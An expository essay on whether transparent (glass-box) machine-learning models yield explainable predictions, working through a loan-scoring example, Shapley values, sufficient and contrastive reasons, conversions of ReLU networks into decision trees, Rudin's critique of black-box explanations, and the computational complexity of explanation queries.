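# Does a transparent model give explainable predictions? Glass-box models, complexity and accuracy

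## What it means to explain a model and to explain a prediction

Explainable machine learning is the study of how people can understand what a trained model does in general and why it gave a particular output. Lipton noted in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that models already helped decide who got credit and, in some courts, who stayed in detention. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Schwalbe and Finzel link the field's later growth partly to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of May 2018, which pushed companies and researchers to take a "right of explanation" seriously.

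One way to get explanations is to build a glass-box model, whose structure (its weights, rules or curves) a person can read directly. Another is to use a black-box model, whose computation is too complicated to read or which its owner keeps secret, and work out explanations afterwards. Much of the appeal of glass-box models rests on the assumption that whoever can read the model can also explain any prediction it makes. Whether that is true depends on what "explaining a prediction" means. The phrase has several meanings, and even for a model that fits on one line, an explanation in one sense may not be an explanation in another.

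### Models, from a weighted sum to a neural network

A feature is one item of information about a case, such as an applicant's income. A model is a rule that turns the values of the features into a prediction. In training, a computer program adjusts the numbers or rules inside the model until its predictions match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as the program can manage. The finished model then gives predictions for new cases.

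Linear models are the simplest to write down. They multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. Imagine a lender with five yes/no features, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no: no late payments in two years (a), debts below a third of income (b), a bank account more than five years old (c), home ownership (d), and a salary paid into an account with this lender (e). The score is 4a + 3b + 2c + 2d + 1e, and the lender approves scores of 7 or more. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use the older name perceptron for a weighted sum with a threshold. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO also uses a linear model. It trains its models with logistic regression, which converts the sum into a probability, and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

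A decision tree puts each case through a branching series of tests that ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. The lender's tree might test a first, then b if the answer is yes, and approve the applicant if the answer is yes again. A rule list is a series of if-then rules read from top to bottom. The first rule that applies gives the prediction, and a default at the end covers the remaining cases. The lender's whole policy fits in one rule list: if a and b, approve; if a and at least two of c, d and e, approve; if b, c and d, approve; otherwise refuse. These rules approve exactly the same applicants as the weighted sum does.

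Like a linear model, a generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one contribution per feature, but each contribution follows its own learned curve, so the effect of age, for example, can rise until fifty and then fall. Some GAMs add terms for pairs of features. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves and pair terms with boosted trees.

Ensembles combine several models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which the members vote and either the majority or a weighted total decides. Random forests and boosted trees are the usual examples. A neural network stacks layers of weighted sums and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each step is school arithmetic, but there may be many millions of steps.

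### Reading a model and explaining its output

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all inputs, while a local explanation describes why it gave one particular prediction. Schwalbe and Finzel give "Why was this example classified as a car?" as an example of a question that calls for a local explanation. The lender's formula is a complete global explanation because anyone who has it can compute the outcome for each of the 32 possible applicants. An applicant who has received a letter from the lender wants a local explanation of her own outcome.

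Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some come directly from the model's structure. Others, called post-hoc explanations, come from a separate procedure run after training, such as a program that highlights the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive, or one that finds similar past cases. Lipton compares these to the way people explain their own decisions. People can do this even though nobody can read their brains, and the process that produces the explanation may differ from the one that produced the decision. He therefore treats post-hoc explanations as useful but risky. In one system he describes, one model plays a game and a second is trained to reproduce human players' comments. The second model's output can sound right without describing how the first chooses its moves.

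Many authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish interpretability from attribution. They treat interpretability as a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone, and attribution as the narrower task of dividing one prediction among the features.

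Lipton calls a readable model "transparent" and distinguishes three senses of the word. One of them, simulatability, applies to the model as a whole and requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and go through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. The loan score meets this requirement because it takes four additions and a comparison with 7. A weighted sum over thousands of features would not, which is why Lipton denies that any class of model is transparent by nature.

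Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a plain meaning, as "diastolic blood pressure over 150" does in a medical decision tree. If the lender replaced feature b with an anonymous index from a data broker, the sum would be just as short, but the applicant would learn much less from it. Lipton warns that even with familiar features, the meaning of a weight depends on which other features the model includes. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the features also cover old age, infancy and weak immunity.

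Algorithmic transparency is about training. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on a new dataset. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. Such a guarantee is useful to a lender that retrains its model every month, but it does little for the applicant, because the lender may know exactly how training produced the weights and still not have explained its decision to her.

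*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a widely used survey, orders Lipton's three senses of transparency into levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. To make this ordering work, the survey defines algorithmic transparency more loosely than Lipton did, as openness to mathematical analysis. In its chart of model classes, linear models, trees, rule learners and GAMs can reach any of the three levels, depending on their size and features, while tree ensembles and neural networks reach none. The chart also lists post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for every transparent class and "needed" for all the others.

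That column is the natural thought in its shortest form. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do grant in their text that even linear and logistic regression may need post-hoc explanation if the audience is not expert. But the audience is only part of the difficulty, as the loan score shows.

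### One loan decision, explained several ways

Suppose an applicant has every feature except home ownership. Her values for a to e are (1, 1, 1, 0, 1), so her score is 4 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 10, and the lender approves the loan. Why was she approved?

Reading out the sum is a correct answer. It leaves open which of those points she needed, given that she has three to spare.

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the prediction whatever the other inputs are. For a model f and an applicant x, a set of features S is a sufficient reason if the output stays f(x) when the features outside S take their values from any other possible applicant z. Here a and b together are worth 7 points, so {a, b} guarantees approval even if everything else goes to zero. The set {a, c, e} also guarantees approval, at 4 + 2 + 1 points. Without a, the applicant's remaining points come to 6, which does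 not guarantee approval.

Both sets are minimal, because neither would be sufficient if any member were removed. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, reserve the term "abductive explanation" for minimal sets of this kind, also called prime implicant explanations. Barceló and colleagues do not include minimality in their definition of a sufficient reason, but ask for the one with the fewest features, which here is {a, b}. The choice matters to the applicant because the shorter answer does not tell her that her old account and her salary would have been enough even if her debts had been higher.

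A contrastive reason is a set S of features whose change could alter the prediction while the others stay the same. Formally, for some input z, the model's output differs from f(x) when the features in S take their values from z and the rest keep theirs from x. Losing a lowers the score to 6, which is not enough, so {a} is a contrastive reason by itself. Losing b alone leaves 7, which is enough, but losing b and c leaves 5 and losing b and e leaves 6. Losing c and e leaves 7. The minimal contrastive reasons are therefore {a}, {b, c} and {b, e}.

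Each list can be derived from the other. A change can endanger the approval only if it breaks every sufficient reason for it, so it must involve at least one feature from {a, b} and at least one from {a, c, e}. The minimal sets that do this are {a}, {b, c} and {b, e}, which are the contrastive reasons. Mathematicians call such sets minimal hitting sets. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that the relation holds in both directions for any prediction of any model that can be expressed in logic. The relation also holds beyond sums, and *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) works through it for a list of three rules. One consequence, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a proposition, is that a feature occurs in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some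 minimal contrastive one; home ownership, d, occurs in neither kind.

"Could alter" is a weak claim, because if the applicant misses a payment and buys a house in the same year, her score is 8 and the loan is still approved. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva define a stronger kind of explanation, the conjunctive counterfactual, which consists of the features that change plus a supporting set that must stay fixed for the new outcome to be certain. For the change {a}, the support is {d}. With a and d both at zero, the remaining features add up to at most 6, and refusal is certain. The feature d appears in no minimal reason for the approval, but guaranteeing the refusal requires holding it fixed.

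Sufficient reasons are all or nothing, but counting completions gives a graded measure. We fix some of the features, try every combination of values for the others, and count how often the lender approves. With only a fixed at 1, the lender approves 12 of the 16 completions. With only b fixed at 1 the count is 10, and with only e fixed at 1 it is 8. With nothing fixed, the lender approves 14 of all 32 possible applicants. Barceló and colleagues point out that such a count is equivalent to a probability if the free features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

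The Shapley value takes over that kind of averaging and uses it to give each feature a number. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players; Lundberg and Lee proposed it as the common measure behind several existing methods for explaining predictions. Start with an applicant about whom one knows nothing. If each feature is 1 half the time, her expected score is 6. Now reveal the features one after another, and credit each with the change in the expected score at the moment when it comes in. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all the orders in which one could reveal them, of which there are 120 for five features. As a formula, with n features in the set N,

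$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where v(S) is the expected output to someone who knows only the features in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For a linear model with independent features, there is no need to go through the orders. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that each feature then gets the same credit in every order, equal to its weight times its distance from its mean. The applicant's credits are 4 × ½ = 2 for a, 1.5 for b, 1 for c, −1 for d and 0.5 for e. They add up to 4, the difference between her score of 10 and the average of 6.

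Those figures divide up the score, but the applicant may care more about the decision. Bassan and colleagues apply the formula to a classifier's yes or no, so that v(S) becomes the chance of approval given the features in S. The effect of learning a feature now depends on the order in which the features are learned. Learning feature a first raises the chance from 44% to 75%, while learning it last raises it from 50% to 100%. Averaging over all the orders divides the credit differently from before.

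| Feature | Applicant's value | Points earned | Shapley value, score | Shapley value, approval | In minimal sufficient reasons | In minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.39 | {a, b}, {a, c, e} | {a} |
| b | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.13 | {a, b} | {b, c}, {b, e} |
| c | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.08 | {a, c, e} | {b, c} |
| d | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.09 | none | none |
| e | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | {a, c, e} | {b, e} |

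A clean payment record counts for a third more than low debts in the score, but about three times as much as low debts in the approval.

Researchers have disagreed about cases like the row for d. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* calls a feature irrelevant if it appears in no abductive and no contrastive explanation, and d fits that description. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports that such features can still have nonzero Shapley values, and treats this as misleading. It is misleading if one takes a Shapley value to measure what the decision needed. But the −1 is also true of this applicant, because having no house makes her score one point lower than it would be, on average, if nobody had checked whether she had one. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two such explanations is correct, because each follows from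 its own assumptions, and that seems right for the loan.

Shapley values depend on assumptions that can be easy to miss. If nine applicants in ten had a clean payment record, the Shapley value of a for the score would drop from 2 to 0.4, even though the model and the applicant were the same. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) makes clear that independence between features ties a linear model's Shapley values to each feature's own distance from its mean. When features are dependent, the values also depend on how v(S) treats unknown features. Suppose that a and b always occur together. If v(S) conditions on the known features, learning either one reveals both, and they share the credit equally, at 1.75 each, despite their different weights. If v(S) instead fills in unknown features from the general population, whatever the known features are, the values stay at 2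 and 1.5. Sarpong and Commey list both as standard options. Sufficient reasons also depend on the population, since {a} alone would guarantee the loan for every possible applicant if a and b always occurred together.

So a reader who fully understands the loan score still has to decide which explanation to give. The contrastive reasons are most useful to an applicant worried about keeping her loan, while the sufficient reasons are most useful to a lender who has to defend the approval.

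The loan score is readable and its predictions can be explained, provided one accepts several explanations instead of one. But it is small enough that a person can check all 32 possible applicants by hand. With thirty yes/no features, the formula would still fit on a page, but there would be over a billion possible applicants. Whether an explanation can be found without checking them all depends on the model and on the kind of explanation.

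Under the four definitions, an explainable prediction doesn't require a readable model, because the definitions depend only on which inputs lead to which outputs. A neural network that approved the same 14 possible applicants and refused the same 18 would have the same sufficient and contrastive reasons, the same counts, and the same Shapley values for the approval. The work needed to find them could differ, and so could a person's ability to check the result without relying on another program.

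## Arguments that a transparent model need not give explainable predictions

The loan score is easy to work through because it has only five features, but linear models and decision trees can be any size. For this reason, Lipton calls no class of model transparent by nature. People will disagree about how long a calculation may reasonably take, but he thinks their limits can differ by only a few orders of magnitude, because human attention is limited. Every class of model includes some that would take far longer to work through than anyone would consider reasonable. An unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can therefore be less transparent than a compact neural network.

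The conclusion holds if transparency is measured by counting steps. A network with five inputs and two hidden units needs a dozen multiplications, while a weighted sum over five thousand features needs five thousand, so the network is easier to check by hand. But people also want to know what each part of a model does. In the weighted sum, a weight has the same effect for every applicant, so an applicant who asks about her late payments can look up one number, whereas in the network the effect of a late payment can depend on everything else in her file. The longer model can therefore do better on decomposability, Lipton's requirement that each part of a model have a plain meaning.

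Trees further complicate the argument because, as Lipton notes, the number of nodes can grow much faster than the length of the path that one case takes from the root to a leaf. A balanced tree with twenty yes/no questions on each path has 1,048,576 leaves. At one leaf per second, a person would need about twelve days to read them all, but could check a single prediction in a minute or two. Lipton therefore suggests that there may be two kinds of simulatability, one that depends on the size of the whole model and one that depends on the work needed for a single prediction. With a weighted sum, a person has to go through the whole model to check even one prediction, because every prediction uses every feature.

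The twenty answers on the path are also a kind of explanation. They guarantee the prediction, because any case with the same answers reaches the same leaf. But an applicant can't learn from them what would have changed the prediction. Finding that out requires looking at other leaves, and there are a million of them.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for glass-box models, and an appendix to her essay relies on the difference between a whole model and the part needed to explain one prediction. She describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The model could have hundreds of rules, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies to her, because that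 rule is enough for a refusal whatever else is in her file.

The trick works only for refusals. An applicant is approved when no rule applies to her, so to explain an approval the lender has to name, for each of several hundred rules, a condition that she doesn't meet. One good fact about her may block many rules at once, but a few such facts won't necessarily block them all. Rudin assumes that the lender owes reasons only for refusals, which is fair for lending but not for a parole board that has to defend releases as well as detentions.

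### A chess program and a chess player

A procedure can be short enough to describe in a paragraph and still produce decisions that nobody can explain briefly. One example is minimax, a classic method for playing games by computer. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own next moves, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores every final position, then chooses the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program.

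In an online discussion about AI alignment, one participant imagined asking a human and a minimax program to each justify a chess move. The human sent her queen into enemy territory because she wanted to be more aggressive. She admits that she sees no route to checkmate, but she plans to bring in a bishop next and then try to force a win. The program's reason for moving a rook is that it analysed 918,912 moves and countermoves and found the one with the lowest possible loss under its scoring system.

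The participant's distinction was close to the one between global and local explanations. People can understand the structure of minimax or a small decision tree, and therefore how it behaves on any input. A large decision tree, or a student who shows her work in an exam, may explain only a particular output.

One argument uses the example of minimax, which people understand completely. The real reason it chooses a move is the whole search, which doesn't help someone who wants to know what the move was for. So understanding a procedure completely need not provide a usable reason for what it did.

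The second premise is the doubtful one. "Why the rook?" may have no short answer, but "why not take the pawn?" can often be answered by giving the reply that would have punished the capture. If the program looks only one move and one reply ahead, a single reply is enough to rule out each alternative. Deeper searches need more. When every position offers the same number of moves and the depth is even, the smallest number of final positions needed to prove the best move's value is roughly twice the square root of the total. For 918,912 positions that is about 1,900, still far too many to read. A readable procedure therefore makes only some questions about a decision easy to answer.

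The other participant, who had argued for structural understanding, agreed that the human's answer was more likely to reveal specific high-level mistakes and that a chess player could give advice based on it. But he thought the program's answer was easier to analyse mathematically, generalised better across boards and was less likely to be made up. It also showed more directly how to improve the player, by making it search further ahead. He wanted this kind of understanding for systems not yet deployed, which will meet situations their developers can't simulate. The first participant worried about a system that goes wrong on one unfamiliar input, where explaining its behaviour on that input might expose the fault.

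This reply doesn't show that a readable model's predictions are explainable. Anyone who makes it accepts that the program's answer is less useful to a chess player than the human's, and prefers the program's answer on other grounds. Those are good grounds for an engineer. There is also a real risk that the human is inventing her explanation, since her story about her queen may have little to do with what happened in her head.

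In *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica quotes her co-blogger Keith's reply to people who excuse opaque models because human judgement is opaque too. Keith grants that people can't say exactly how they recognise a handwritten 2, but he argues that a prediction model is an abstraction people built, and that they can work out what it implies, at least until it becomes too complex. Jessica wonders how far this goes, since a single unit in a neural network is also a simple abstraction, a linear regression inside a non-linear function. She isn't sure that thinking about single units helps anyone understand the much more complex behaviour of the whole network.

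### Every ReLU network is also a decision tree

The most common of those non-linear functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A hidden unit that uses ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so the whole network can be rewritten as a decision tree.

Suppose the lender replaces its loan score with a small network. One hidden unit computes max(0, 4a + 3b − 3), a second computes max(0, 2c + 2d + e − 2), and the lender approves the loan if the two outputs add up to at least 3. The network can be turned into a tree that first tests whether 4a + 3b is more than 3, then whether 2c + 2d + e is more than 2. These tests determine which units are on, and for each pair of results the network reduces to a single sum.

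| Is 4a + 3b more than 3? | Is 2c + 2d + e more than 2? | The network reduces to | The lender approves if the applicant has |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 4a + 3b + 2c + 2d + e − 5 | at least 8 points on the old score |
| yes | no | 4a + 3b − 3 | both a and b |
| no | yes | 2c + 2d + e − 2 | all of c, d and e |
| no | no | 0 | (never) |

This is a tree with four leaves, and it agrees with the network about every possible applicant. With more layers the same thing happens repeatedly. Write W₀, W₁ and W₂ for the weights of a network with two hidden layers, and A₁ and A₂ for matrices that have a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Leaving out constants and any final conversion to a probability, the output is

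$$f(x)=W_2A_2W_1A_1W_0\,x$$

Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the product is a single matrix, so the network computes a weighted sum of the original inputs. The weights in the second layer's tests depend on the outcomes of the first layer's tests, so the computation branches like a tree.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that for every feedforward ReLU network there is a regression tree that gives exactly the same output for every input. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves an equivalent result for fully connected networks with one output and gives an algorithm that builds the tree. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, extend the conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks, which are used for images and sequences. The conversion is exact whenever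 the network's non-linear function consists of straight pieces. Curved functions can only be approximated, and a good approximation may need a great many pieces.

Converting a neural network into a decision tree can produce a very large tree, because every hidden unit adds a level and can double the number of branches. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) designs networks that represent trees, and shows that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2^M leaves. A network with 300 units, which is tiny by current standards, can therefore represent a tree with about 2 × 10^90 leaves, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

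Real trees can be smaller, because some on/off patterns are contradictory and no input produces them. If a network has two inputs and one hidden layer of thirty units, each unit divides the plane of possible inputs along a straight line, and thirty lines cut a plane into at most 466 regions. A tree without the impossible branches therefore has at most 466 leaves, compared with the roughly one billion that the doubling rule would allow. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts controllers, networks that choose the next action of a machine or process, into exactly equivalent trees. Some controllers use only a few measurements, so their trees may be small enough to be practical, unlike the tree for a network that takes a photograph as input.

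The equivalence defeats the claim that a model is explainable because it is a decision tree, since every ReLU network would then be explainable too. These trees do differ from the ones people usually have in mind. Each test combines many features, while a doctor's flow chart checks blood pressure at one node and age at the next. But restricting each test to one feature doesn't limit how hard a tree can be to read. With yes/no features, a tree that tests every feature in turn can reproduce any model, with up to 32 leaves for the five loan features and over a billion for thirty.

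The shortcut of following a single path is also of little use here. The path has one test for every hidden unit, each over many inputs, so following it takes about as much work as running the network. The single weighted sum at the end of the path is valuable, though, because it describes the network exactly for every input in the same region.

Monke and colleagues concede that their trees may be too complex to understand, so they take their explanations from these sums instead. They compared these explanations with those of common post-hoc methods, including LIME, which fits a simple model to a black box's outputs near one case, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The methods disagreed, especially in more complex cases, and only the tree-based method gave the right answer where the researchers already knew it. That should worry users of LIME and SHAP, although "importance" has several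 meanings and, as Monke and colleagues admit, such a comparison can favour the meaning its designers prefer. They also report that their method may still have trouble scaling to image tasks.

### Explaining each decision from a secret model

A company can also explain predictions to people who never see its model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) starts with a problem for lenders. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a specific explanation. But a competitor can copy a lender's model by submitting invented applications and training its own model on the answers, and explanations make this easier because each one reveals the outcome for a whole group of applicants.

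Faithful Defense assumes a model like the one in Rudin's appendix, with a set of rules, any one of which leads to refusal. Suppose one rule refuses everybody with an income below $5,000. If the lender quotes that rule to a refused 19-year-old, it also tells the competitor that everybody else in that income group is refused. Faithful Defense adds other conditions that are true of the applicant, so the notice might read "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under", which is true and covers far fewer people. Formally, an explanation is faithful if it contains every condition of some rule that the applicant meets, even if it contains other conditions too.

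The program chooses the extra conditions so that as few people as possible in the lender's data fit the explanation, subject to a limit on its length. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, and no known fast method always finds the best answer. A greedy procedure, which keeps adding whichever condition excludes the most people, is guaranteed to exclude at least 63% as many as the best choice would, and usually took less than a tenth of a second. An exact solver usually finished within seconds. When a new applicant fits an explanation the lender has already given to somebody else, the program reuses it and so reveals nothing new.

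Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets against simulated competitors that each made 2,000 queries. Its explanations revealed the outcomes of fewer people than either the bare rules or the rules with randomly chosen additions. On two of the datasets, the competitors' copies were also usually worse, and sometimes hardly better than if the lender had given no explanations. The advantage was less clear on the third, a loan approval dataset.

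They also measured how often an explanation for a refusal fitted someone whom the model would not refuse. For Faithful Defense, the rate was zero on all three datasets. This follows from the definition, since anyone who fits the explanation meets a complete rule, so the zeros confirm only that the program works. For LIME, which the researchers had to adapt to the format, the rates were 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3%.

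The explanations are true, but they can mislead. An applicant who reads "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under" may wait until she turns 21 to reapply, and the lender will refuse her again. In the terms of the loan example, her reason is sufficient but not minimal, and she may mistake it for a contrastive one. Zhong and colleagues argue that the notice is legitimate because the lender could split its rule into two, one for applicants up to 20 and one for those over 20, without changing any decision, and then quote one of the new rules in full. That is correct, but if a model's owner can rewrite its rules at will without changing its behaviour, "the rule that the model used" is a weaker guide to what mattered than it sounds. Zhong and colleagues recommend telling applicants that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but applicants given that warning still wouldn't know that part of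 the stated reason made no difference.

Only the lender needs the model for such a notice. Faithful Defense works by copying out a rule, and the applicant cannot confirm that the lender copied it honestly.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's main argument is against training a black box and then a second, simpler model to explain it. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If the second model were completely faithful to what the first one computes, it would equal the first, so the original would already be interpretable and nobody would need a black box. An explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, and a person who receives one can't tell whether hers is among them. A glass-box model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that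 produced the prediction.

The argument that a faithful explanation can replace a black box works only if the explanation is also readable. A decision tree with 10^90 leaves can give the same output as a neural network on every input without making the network any more interpretable. But when a readable model matches the black box on every input, it makes practical sense to use the readable model instead.

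Even then it applies only to explanations meant to reproduce the whole model. "Everyone with a clean payment record and low debts gets a loan" is exactly true of the lender's small network in the table above. The statement covers only those applicants, so it can be faithful without being a second copy of the network. The weighted sum at the end of a path is likewise faithful within its region. For a large network, such statements are hard to find and prove.

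Her second point is that a model can match another's outputs and still give a false description of how the other works. Suppose a program predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in the data Rudin has seen. A second model could therefore reproduce most of the predictions with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", and a judge who read that would wrongly believe that the program uses race.

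Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race made a difference after allowing for age and criminal history, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear, so the race term may have approximated curves that the linear model couldn't represent. She says only that COMPAS may not depend on race, and outsiders can't inspect the formula to find out because the company keeps it secret.

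This objection is stronger than the one about 90% agreement, but its force depends on which inputs the two models agree on. If the first model does not take race as an input, changing only a person's race never changes its prediction. A second model that uses race will therefore disagree with it about some imaginary person who matches a real one in age and record but not in race. Agreement on every possible input would rule out the false explanation, but perfect agreement on past cases proves little, because those cases may not include anyone like that.

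An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Saliency maps mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph, one giving the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Each may correctly mark the parts that affect the output, but neither shows how the network uses them.

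She is less convincing about counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed a decision. A lender might tell a refused applicant that $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings would have been enough, when a job that pays $500 more a week would also have been enough and easier for the applicant to get. The lender doesn't know what is easy for the applicant, but this is just as true of a lender with a glass-box model. There were three minimal contrastive reasons for one approval under the loan score, and the formula doesn't rank them by likelihood. The advantage of a readable formula is that the applicant can search for the easiest change herself, if the lender lets her see it.

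Whether a model is readable is a separate question from whether it is secret. Rudin believes, based on its documentation, that COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if the company published it. She compares it with a three-rule list, based on age, sex and past offences, that she says predicts new arrests equally well. Benchmarks are needed to test her broader claim that readable models need not be less accurate when the features are meaningful.

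### Whether transparency is necessary, and for whom

Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, accept much of Rudin's case and deny that it is enough. "Ante-hoc" is their word for interpretability that a model has by design. They call transparency necessary but insufficient for comprehension, because between a visible structure and a person's understanding somebody has to do some reasoning. They compress this into a formula that Sokol had proposed earlier with a co-author:

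$$\text{Explainability}=\text{Reasoning}(\text{Transparency}\mid\text{Context})$$

Whether a prediction is explainable depends on the context, including the situation and what the person already knows. A sparse linear model is transparent, but if another program has scrambled its features into meaningless numbers, no amount of reasoning will make it informative. An overwhelmingly large decision tree is more promising. Nobody understands it as a whole, but a program can extract a short rule from it, or compare two adjacent leaves and report which change would move a case from one to the other.

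The program that compares leaves blurs the line between reading a model and explaining it afterwards. It runs after training, so its output is post-hoc by the usual definition, but that output is certain to be true of the model because it comes from the model's own structure. Sokol and Vogt propose to classify explanations by where their information comes from. They call an explanation endogenous if it comes directly from the model and uses the same features, and exogenous if it comes from a second model or a different representation of the data. Most of Rudin's criticisms apply to exogenous explanations, and she accepts an endogenous explanation when she lets a lender show one rule out of hundreds.

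The claim that transparency is insufficient for explainable predictions is well supported. The chess program is enough to establish it, as is the tree with a million leaves for anyone who wants to know what to change. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own, but it cites a study that illustrates how people can see a model's whole structure and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. People who looked at a decision tree tended to name the feature at the root as the most important, which it need not be.

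The claim that transparency is necessary for explaining a prediction is harder to defend. Sokol and Vogt acknowledge that a counterfactual can be true of a model even if the program that found it used only the model's inputs and outputs. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt has learned something true about a model that neither she nor the program can read, though the statement covers only her case and may not hold for her neighbour. Transparency is necessary for understanding how a model works, which is what Sokol and Vogt mostly have in mind. It also helps in making a true and useful statement about one prediction, and is often the best guarantee of one, but it isn't required.

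Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), distinguishes three kinds of transparency: knowledge of the algorithm, of how the code implements it, and of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used. The third kind is easy to overlook in discussions of glass-box models, but Rudin's account of COMPAS shows why it matters. People type in more than 130 entries for each score. If each entry had a 1% chance of error, independent of the others, 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake. Even if the formula were published, a prisoner could not tell from it that her score was high because of a typing error on her form. To find the mistake, she would also need the record of her own case.

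The chess program, however, can have all three kinds of transparency. Anyone can read the algorithm and the code, and a log could list all 918,912 moves. None of this would help the person who asked about the rook, because she lacks a summary, which would have to leave out some of that detail.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), John Zerilli argues that research on explaining neural networks has been broadly right to put intelligibility ahead of completeness, and sometimes ahead of realism about how the network computes its predictions. Rudin would call many such explanations wrong, but the disagreement is narrower than it looks if one separates incomplete explanations from false ones. A refused applicant can use one true reason out of several, but a false reason, however easy to follow, may lead her to spend a year fixing something that had no bearing on the decision.

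## Proofs about how hard it is to explain one prediction of a single model

We can check every possible input for the loan score, but this is infeasible for larger models. A hundred yes/no features allow about 10^30 inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years. Barceló and colleagues worked out where faster methods exist for three classes of model and compared the classes on that basis.

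### Explanations as computational problems

Barceló and colleagues express each kind of explanation as a query that a computer must answer for any model and any input, and study how fast the required computation grows with the size of the model. Their queries concern sufficient reasons, counts of completions, and the smallest number of features that must change to reverse the prediction.

Computational complexity theory sorts such problems into classes. A problem is in the class P (polynomial time) if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or its cube, which is a million for an input of size 100.

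NP contains the yes/no problems in which a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, "Can changing at most three features reverse this network's prediction?" is in NP because a computer can check a proposed change by running the network once, though finding a change that works may be much harder. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

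coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Deciding whether a set of values guarantees the prediction is in coNP, because a single counterexample proves that it doesn't.

Deciding whether a small sufficient reason exists is harder still, because even someone who guesses the right set of features has to solve a coNP problem to check that it guarantees the prediction. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Researchers believe that P, NP, Σ₂ᵖ and #P are each strictly harder than the one before, but they haven't proved it, so all the comparisons below depend on such assumptions.

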